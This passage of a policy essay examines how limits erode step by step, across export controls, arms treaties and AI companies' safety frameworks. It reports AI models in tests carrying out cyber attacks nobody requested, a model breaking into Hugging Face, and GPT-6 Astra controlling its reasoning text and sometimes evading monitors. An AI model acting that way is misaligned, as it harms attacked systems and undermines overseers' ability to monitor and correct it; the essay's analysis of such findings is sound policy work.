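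In export law, the burden of justification can shift, and it may achieve little. When officials replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review, exporters no longer had to overcome an expected refusal. The 1990s law on computers required the president to justify each higher ceiling, but Congress had asked only for a report and a waiting period, not for a vote. The ceilings rose even when GAO found the reports inadequate.

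### Telling an update from erosion

One way to tell whether a new number is an update or a step in the erosion of the limit is to ask whether the people who set it checked whether it still prevents the harm the limit was meant to prevent. Comparing it with last year's number, or with the products about to go on sale, is not enough.

The 2002 rise to 190,000 MTOPS does badly on this test. Officials looked at which machines would be on the market, but not at what a weapons programme could do with machines rated between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS. The 2006 change does better, because officials asked which kinds of computer mattered for military work. The 2023 revision of the chip rule does well on CSET's reading, because it dealt with a way to train large models that the first threshold had missed.

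The H200 decision is harder to classify. The original reason for the limit was China's military modernisation. Kessler's argument about the American technology ecosystem may be a good one, but it doesn't show that the military danger has become smaller. It would have to show that the benefits now outweigh the danger, and a government that believes this has changed the purpose of its limit as well as the level.

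The test requires whoever sets a limit to write down the reason along with the number. A company could still commission a review to justify a figure it had already chosen. One check is whether the review could have led to a lower number. In the American computer reviews, the Energy Department's finding about India and Pakistan was a reason for a lower ceiling, but the next revision more than tripled the ceiling for military buyers.

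## General-purpose and fixed-purpose technologies

The United States kept raising its ceilings on computer exports partly because offices and universities wanted the same kinds of machines as weapons designers. By contrast, offices did not have to give anything up when governments banned blinding lasers in 1995. How long a limit lasts may therefore depend on how much people use the technology for other purposes.

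### What makes a technology general-purpose

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, described a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use as an input, that has a lot of room for improvement, and that makes research in those industries more productive as it improves. They suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples, and semiconductors and computers as current ones. A fixed-purpose technology has only one or a few uses, so a limit on the technology also limits those uses.

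A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose. Uranium enrichment, for example, makes reactor fuel and bomb material, and very little else. General-purpose technologies that are not dual-use are harder to find, because almost every technology has some military use. Even electric motors turn gun turrets. But motors add little to the harm someone could do without them, and nobody proposes limiting them. If "dual-use" requires a real contribution to serious harm, electric motors are general-purpose but not dual-use.

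AI is both a general-purpose and a fixed-purpose technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect bioterrorists to find some use for large language models simply because people in most fields do.

The generality of AI models strengthens several premises of the small-steps argument. A developer who forgoes a gain in a general model also withholds it from programmers, doctors and translators, so more benefits are lost than if the developer had forgone a gain in a weapon. The technology improves for reasons unrelated to weapons, so a harmful ability can grow while nobody is working on it. Once other industries have built products on a technology, withdrawing it harms them too, so accepted steps are harder to reverse.

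### Which technologies governments can agree to limit

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to control it. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. Battleships had heavy armour and large guns that merchant ships lacked, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can look identical to one that enriches it for bombs. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

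If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones may learn how the company makes its best commercial motors. Vaynman and Volpe combine these two properties, how alike the uses look and how widespread the technology is.

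| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them |
| **Many uses** | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Satellites, cyber weapons, recent drones: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

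They compared these predictions with the record of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Their main example of the dead zone is the negotiations over anti-satellite weapons. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a ban. Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections would disclose too much. A few years later the same two governments agreed on complex inspections for missiles, so distrust alone does not explain the failure.

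Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings to tell what it was for. Governments would be reluctant to allow this, because similar algorithms would be running in many other weapons and products. The problem is at least as bad for individual misuse, since well-meaning and malicious users share the same unaltered model.

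Their forecast is about treaties between rival states and leaves out politics. It applies less well to a company's own capability thresholds. A developer can examine its own model without exposing secrets, and can admit government testers under a contract that protects those secrets. Chips and data centres are easier to find and count than algorithms, which helps explain why governments have often limited hardware instead.

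A technology can also move into the dead zone. Satellites did a few specialised jobs at the start of the space age, but by the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors were using them too. Satellites became hard to regulate through many separate decisions to use them for ordinary purposes, without anyone deciding to make them so. This closely resembles the process in the small-steps argument, except that it reduced the chance of agreeing on a limit instead of eroding one already in force.

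### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on lasers that blind people, with the support of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Lasers had many other uses, from surgery to measuring distances on the battlefield, so a general ban was impractical. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers only weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to someone wearing glasses. It applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions, and forbids governments to transfer such weapons to anyone.

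The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* requires armed forces using other lasers to take all feasible precautions, including training, against causing permanent blindness. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the protocol allows armies to use these lasers in combat and recognises that some accidental blinding may occur.

The United States at first opposed any ban on blinding laser weapons. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the American delegate Michael Matheson, who argued in January 1995 that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian gain. Nine months later, governments adopted a text narrow enough not to cover those lasers. By then, the US Defense Department had reversed its position and cancelled its research on blinding weapons.

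The ban on blinding lasers has largely held, even though it covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind, and a dishonest maker could claim that such a weapon was designed to dazzle sensors. Its success fits the idea that a limit lasts when it covers an object with one purpose. But armies also doubted that blinding lasers would be much use, so governments gave up little. By contrast, governments wanted to keep their bombers when the United States proposed abolishing them at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34. Some delegates also objected that a country with airliners could evade a ban on bombers.

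A ban modelled on the laser protocol could cover an AI system trained specifically to design toxins, but it would not cover a general model that had learned the same ability from chemistry textbooks.

### Chemical weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose, because industry depends on many dangerous chemicals and the convention could not ban them all. Factories use phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, to make plastics. Under the convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose.

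The convention also has three lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors check. Chlorine is on none of them, because cities use it to treat drinking water, but filling a bomb with it is still illegal. International investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on towns. This was a breach of the convention, and Syria could not defend itself on the grounds that chlorine is unlisted.

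The purpose test also covers chemicals that the lists omit. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not on any list. The definition already prohibited it as a weapon, and member states added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019. A list alone would have become less effective each time a chemist made something new, much as a fixed threshold for computers did as the machines improved.

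Definitions based on purpose are useful only if someone can find out the purpose. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that the convention's inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and supervise their destruction, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. Even chemical inspections were contentious, and Vaynman and Volpe report that companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets.

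AI developers already judge requests partly by purpose, through usage policies and filters. But the convention's test relies heavily on quantity. A firm that holds 50 tonnes of a chemical and makes nothing from it would have to explain why it holds so much. An AI user who wants help with a weapon may need only a few answers, and can reuse them without making further requests. The content of some requests reveals their purpose, but others would look the same coming from a student.

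### Uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment has only a few uses, like a fixed-purpose technology, but the boundary between them is a level of enrichment on a continuous scale. Natural uranium contains about 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and leftover "tails" with less. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium usually has about 90 per cent.

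The effort involved is called separative work. Suppose a plant takes *F* kilograms of feed with a uranium-235 share of *f*, and makes *P* kilograms of product with share *p* and *T* kilograms of tails with share *t*. The work is

*W* = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*),

where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The mass of the tails equals the feed minus the product, *T* = *F* − *P*, and the feed required is *F* = *P* × (*p* − *t*) / (*f* − *t*), where *p*, *f* and *t* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, feed and tails. If the tails contain 0.3 per cent, one kilogram at 90 per cent requires 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, and about 193 units of separative work. A plant that kept the same tails fraction but stopped at an intermediate enrichment level would already have done most of that work.

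| Level reached | Uranium needed at that level for 1 kg at 90% | Work so far (units) | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 124 | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 | 100% |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent there are 26, and at 20 per cent there are four. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how close a country is to a weapon. Going from 20 to 60 per cent takes only 7 per cent of the total work.

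In 2015 Iran agreed with six other powers and the European Union to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. That limit alone would have let Iran do nearly two-thirds of the enrichment work for any number of bombs, so the agreement also capped its stock of enriched uranium at about 200 kilograms. That stock could have produced about 7.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, containing about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts as roughly enough for one bomb.

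The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the cap on its stock and then the 3.67 per cent limit, enriching to about 4.5 per cent. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. Iran announced each of these steps and IAEA inspectors confirmed them, so the limit did not wear away unnoticed. Iran maintained that the American withdrawal entitled it to stop complying. If so, the limit was conditional and lapsed when the condition failed, like the bombing pledges of 1939. Britain, France and Germany called Iran's steps violations.

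The response of other governments fits the small-steps argument better. Good measurement let them see the breach, and they protested at every stage, but they did not respond decisively to each step. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent for four years before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

Inspectors could measure nuclear capability partly because nuclear technology has few uses. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but raised no concerns about the rest of German industry or the armed forces. AI has a much wider range of uses, and its developers have no formula like the one for separative work. A model that scores 20 on a test with a threshold of 50 could already have most of what a dangerous model needs, or very little of it.

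### Whether AI improves gradually

Broad measures mostly support the second premise of the small-steps argument, that AI capability rises in small steps. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 about 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra about 167 in September 2026. The best score has not jumped suddenly, although Epoch AI found that in 2024 it began to rise almost twice as fast, at around 15 points a year.

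An index that combines many tests will rise more smoothly than the scores on most of the individual tests, because a jump in one ability moves the overall score only slightly. A person deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know about particular abilities, which can improve much faster than the index.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, had never completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company.

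The average number of steps completed rose less sharply, from 16 to 22. Steady progress can produce a sudden result when every step must succeed. If each of the 32 steps has the same 90 per cent chance of success, an attacker completes them all about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, the figure is 19 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 72 per cent. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent leaps in ability are a product of this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

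Tracking partial progress helps with forecasting, because it may give developers a warning that they would miss by counting only completed attacks. A leap in completed attacks is still harmful, however gradual the progress behind it, because an attacker who takes over a hospital's network does far more damage than one who gives up halfway.

Anthropic's own results showed a larger jump. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders cannot check the claim about training, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model as powerful. However, the British results support the claim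 that the ability had grown quickly.

Later British tests gave similar results. In May 2026 the institute found that the newest models' performance on cyber tasks was improving faster than its earlier trend. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters switched off, carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference may reflect how readily the models attack as well as how skilled they are.

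Kapoor and Narayanan are less impressed by such gains. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that automated tools anyone can download have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. A language model is a smaller advance over those tools than over an unaided expert. This is a good reason to choose the baseline carefully, but finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and the British test measured whether a model could carry out a whole series of steps.

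The second premise therefore holds for overall capability but not reliably for a particular danger. A large jump should be easier to catch than a slow rise, even for a reviewer who compares each model only with the last. Anthropic noticed the jump in Mythos Preview and gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work instead of releasing it to everyone, which counts against the premise that no step is ever refused. But a jump leaves less time to prepare, and a safety buffer wide enough for earlier models may be too narrow for the next one. Once reviewers have accepted one model with the new ability, its successors may look like small steps again.

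### Limiting models or limiting harmful uses

If a dangerous ability can arise as a by-product of a useful one, governments can either limit the model itself or leave it available and try to prevent the harm. Limits might include licensing developers, banning the release of some models' weights, or delaying a release. The argument for limits is that a few companies are easier to supervise than millions of users, and that some harms are too severe to deal with afterwards. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were responding, thinks AI's abilities are unusually hard to predict, even for developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action.

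Their main objection is that such limits would not hold. Controls on nuclear weapons can target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They expect rivals to match the leading models within months, and they write that any attempt to keep the ability in a few hands would "face constant erosion". This process differs from the one in the small-steps argument. Even if a developer refused every dangerous step, its limit would stop preventing the harm once people could get the ability elsewhere.

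They also warn that governments would respond with ever stricter controls, first on published weights, then on access to models over the internet, and perhaps on researchers' travel. This is itself a slippery-slope argument, so they need to explain why the controls wouldn't stop partway. Their reason is that each control would soon fail and create demand for the next. But the history they recount includes a counterexample, in which the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

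Limits on models can also weaken defence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that if developers train models to be useless for finding software flaws, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers build their own. They add that if everyone relies on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone. These objections are strongest for cyber security and weaker for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can use the same skill to repair it before anyone attacks, but finding a weakness in the human body does not provide a way to fix it.

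Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on what they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The best protection against fraudulent emails, for example, is better filters, safer browsers and trained staff, rather than a limit on who can write emails. Against biological attack, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they do not require anyone to judge in advance which model is too capable.

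Vaynman and Volpe make a similar recommendation for a different reason. They suggest managing behaviour where states cannot verify limits on a technology, because other states can observe the effects of an attack more easily than the contents of a computer. They acknowledge that a response would come only after the damage. This delay may be tolerable when a database is stolen, but not when an attack starts an epidemic.

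Resilience also requires a great many people to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their Knight Institute essay that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, that the US government has invested little, and that earlier changes in computer security were painful. Teenagers once brought down major shopping websites. Even a sound policy offers little protection if governments don't carry it out.

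*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, disputes a step in the reasoning of *AI as Normal Technology*. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. The post still accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be right, because strong defences are even more important if the technology is unusual. Whether AI is a normal technology therefore matters less for policy than the two titles suggest.

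A delay can serve both policies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that testing before release could help by giving defenders more time, even if rivals catch up within months. How much this helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. A browser maker can fix a serious flaw in days, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment, so a six-month delay would leave most of that equipment in use.

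## How AI developers have changed their own danger thresholds

A developer is more likely to hold back a dangerous model if it has promised in advance to do so. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to set risk thresholds and to describe what they would do when a model reached them. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

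The Seoul commitment covers development as well as release and makes no exception for what competitors do. But each company writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them, so it can weaken the commitment's requirements without breaking the commitment. Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral both signed, but two years later, in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

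Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies before the summit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a testing group called ARC Evals (now METR) helped Anthropic write its policy, which came out in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a document similar in structure but different in terminology. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the summit, and Meta published one in February 2025.

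### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reaches ASL-3 if, for example, it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Under the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

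Anthropic loosened several parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 2.0, in October 2024. It extended the longest interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because it thought frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. It dropped a promise to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. It also widened the exception that let it loosen its own restrictions, so that the exception applied if any developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 2.1, in March 2025, tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme.

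The change in May 2025 was small, but its timing makes it the most suspicious. The ASL-3 security standard had covered theft of a model's weights by insiders. Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The narrower rule is defensible, because it is extremely hard to stop a skilled engineer from stealing something she works with every day. But that was just as true when Anthropic wrote the broader rule, and the company revised it only when it was about to release a model that the rule would cover.

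In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even if its competitors did not. It would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over them and the risk of catastrophe was also significant. In return, it promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but wants it to reverse what the institute calls the "walk-back on pause commitments".

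### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. Staff would run the same tests on each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

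In April 2025 OpenAI kept its High and Critical thresholds but stopped grading models again after adding safeguards. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can cross the High threshold and still go on sale if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI called its earlier practice of re-running capability tests on safeguarded models "flawed". That criticism has some merit, because a system that bans suspicious accounts may stop many attackers without changing the model's test score.

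Outsiders could check the grade required under the old rule, but they have no comparable way to check whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimise risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the change as "stronger requirements" for minimising risk. The new text requires a report on how each safeguard works and what risk remains. Whether the requirements are stronger depends on how much remaining risk OpenAI's leaders will accept, which the framework does not quantify.

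OpenAI also rewrote the thresholds themselves, and not always in the same direction. For cybersecurity, it previously defined a model as critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Hardly any system could do that for all software, so the condition might never have applied. In 2025, OpenAI changed the wording to "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model will reach sooner. It did not change the other criterion for the critical level, which is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

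Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was rated Critical for weapons risk if it enabled "anyone" to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI removed that condition in 2025. A model that helped complete beginners make a known biological weapon would now be rated High, so OpenAI could sell it with safeguards. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would first have had to reduce the risk far enough to continue developing the model. According to the framework's change log, Critical now means an unprecedented new kind of threat, but the log does not list the deleted condition.

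OpenAI also raised its critical threshold for AI research. In 2023, a model would have reached it by being able to do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computation needed for the same result. In 2025, OpenAI required either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up in progress that lasted several months. Its example of such a speed-up is making an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same improvement would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The speed-up could be confirmed only after several months of faster progress had already happened.

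OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said it would handle the problem through usage rules and investigations. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a need for action by society doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility. The 2023 version of the framework had described a model at the critical level as able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, and OpenAI did not explain why such a model could not cause severe harm.

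Other changes in 2025 made the framework stricter. OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement as a separate risk, and to study whether models hide their abilities during tests or undermine the safeguards placed on them. It also made some of its baselines fixed, which addresses the moving baseline in the small-steps argument. A model counts as High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so help from last year's models cannot raise the threshold.

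Some checks in OpenAI's framework became weaker between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 OpenAI promised monthly reports to its board, yearly safety drills and independent audits of its test results. Under the 2025 version, there is no monthly report, drills have a lower priority, and OpenAI arranges outside testing when it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available. In both versions the company's leaders make the final decision, and the internal group that advises them cannot block it.

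### Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first framework (May 2024), Google DeepMind said that if a model set off an early warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further development or release on hold, or take other steps to stop the model from reaching the threshold unprotected. In February 2025 it added that its use of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections do little for society unless everyone uses them. For instance, securing one company's model weights has limited value if thieves can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

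In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The two companies had reached opposite conclusions about whether much the same danger belonged in a safety framework. Google DeepMind's new version also used the vaguer wording on AI research that Zhu criticised, which omitted the old reference to 2020–2024 rates, whereas OpenAI had just fixed its own baseline for AI research at 2024.

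In its framework of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk, and would not release one with a high risk. A risk counted as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so Meta's model would not meet the threshold if criminals could already reach the same outcome with another model, however dangerous both models were. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's later framework more detailed, with new provisions on losing control of AI, but included Meta among the companies that had weakened their pause pledges.

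The table covers the changes that matter most for the small-steps argument.

| Date and company | Old wording or rule | New wording or rule | Stated reason | Was a model near the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Exception only for an extreme emergency | Exception if any rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would then add little extra risk | Not yet at ASL-3 |
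| February 2025, Google DeepMind | No condition about other developers | Use of the protocols may depend on what others adopt | Some protections work only if widely used | Close: a Gemini model set off a cyber warning that spring |
| April 2025, OpenAI (cyber) | Critical: "across all software projects" | Critical: "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | None specific to this change | No |
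| April 2025, OpenAI (release) | Grade of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Old method of testing was "flawed" | Yes: models were approaching High for biology by June |
| April 2025, OpenAI (weapons) | Critical if "anyone" could create a known threat | Condition removed | Critical now means a new kind of threat | Not at the critical level |
| April 2025, OpenAI (persuasion) | Four levels of risk | No longer tracked | Outside the definition of severe harm | No: recent models had graded medium |
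| May 2025, Anthropic | ASL-3 security covers insiders | Sophisticated insiders left out | Clarifying which attackers the standard covers | Yes: the first ASL-3 model came out eight days later |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind | No threshold for manipulation | Threshold for harmful manipulation | New research on the danger | No |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only with a significant lead over rivals | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Yes: Anthropic found it harder to rule out its next AI research threshold |

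The companies loosened rules both when their models were near a threshold and when they were far from one, so the table does not show that they always waited until a limit was about to restrict them. But both changes that made limits clearly stricter came when no model was close to the threshold, and a company gives up little by adopting a strict rule that doesn't yet apply to any of its products.

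### What happens when a rival is less careful

Three of the four companies have said in writing that a competitor's behaviour could change their own safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 policy that if a rival passed a threshold without protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind made its whole approach partly conditional on competitors' behaviour. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

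OpenAI set conditions on adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce it publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The conditions constrain OpenAI, but they tie its minimum level of protection to the least careful competitor. If a rival's filters stop 40 per cent of attackers, OpenAI could go from stopping 90 per cent to stopping 45 per cent and still be more protective.

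The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks when several companies adopt it. Suppose the careless rival's release leads to 100 successful attacks a year, and each of six other developers treats an increase of less than 5 per cent as not meaningful. They lower their safeguards one after another, and each adds 4 per cent to the existing total, which brings it to 100 × 1.04⁶, or about 127 attacks a year. No developer has broken its own rule, because each compared its contribution with the risk already there.

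These clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment. If a company defines intolerable risk as a certain number of expected deaths, a rival's recklessness does not justify adding more. If it instead defines the threshold by the risk its own model adds, it can lower its safeguards and stay below the threshold, because attackers already have another model to use. Most companies have not published a number, so they can later choose whichever definition suits them.

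I have found no case of a company publicly relying on its rival clause to release a particular model.

OpenAI justified its September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra by citing the strength of its safeguards, and did not invoke its own clause.

### GPT-6 Astra and the critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the critical designation. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

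The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

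OpenAI started adding safeguards while it was still unsure whether the threshold had been reached, choosing the stricter burden of proof for a product worth a great deal of money. Its published examples concern browsers and one operating system, which is arguably short of "many" critical systems, so it could have argued that the threshold was still some way off. It would have had an even better case under the 2023 wording, "all software projects".

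The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a critical model until it specifies adequate safeguards and security standards. Fortune (2026) reported this as a commitment to pause. OpenAI paused part of Astra's training, then restarted the largest paused run on 28 August after putting new requirements in place. The restart satisfies the rule only if those requirements amount to a critical standard. In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI described many measures, such as isolated test environments and encrypted weights, but no general standard that outsiders could apply to the next model.

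OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and on 1 September it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so this was not a breach. But Anthropic had dropped a similar promise about ASL-4, and both companies left the rules for the most dangerous models until last.

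The 2023 text was stricter about timing. It required OpenAI to have safeguards ready by the time a model reached the critical level, and one of its worked examples involved a forecast of critical cyber risk six months ahead. The warning about Astra came from tests "over the past few days". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face that July, and so had not been monitoring it.

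OpenAI's 2023 text required a model to be graded medium or lower, with safeguards in place, before release. For cybersecurity, medium meant a model that might more than double a skilled attacker's speed at key tasks but could not produce advanced attacks on its own. OpenAI no longer gives such grades, so nobody can say for certain whether the public version of Astra would have passed. The 2023 text also allowed OpenAI to restrict a model to trusted users, which is roughly what it did with Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

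The 2025 text required only that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI concluded that they did. Its main figure came from tests with attempts to trick Astra, which refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and watches accounts for repeated abuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work.

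Most of OpenAI's safety evidence compares Astra with Sol, the last accepted model, and this is where the case comes closest to the small-steps argument. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41 per cent with Sol to 8.5 per cent with Astra, a factor of nearly five. But if Astra gives a successful attacker more than five times as much help as Sol, the overall risk has gone up. Evidence that safeguards have improved since the last accepted model therefore doesn't show that they have kept up with the new model's capabilities.

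Astra's own behaviour is a further concern. In 2023 OpenAI said it would need "dependable evidence" that a critical model would not start critical tasks unless told to. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, with the cyber filters off, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to.

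On the public evidence, the release mostly complied with the 2025 framework and did not breach it, although the critical standard was missing. The designation is evidence against erosion, because OpenAI applied a threshold it had written 16 months earlier and changed its plans as a result. The release would have been harder to justify under the 2023 framework. OpenAI loosened that framework in April 2025, when it openly revised it to replace the post-safeguard grade with a judgement.

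### The Future of Life Institute's verdict

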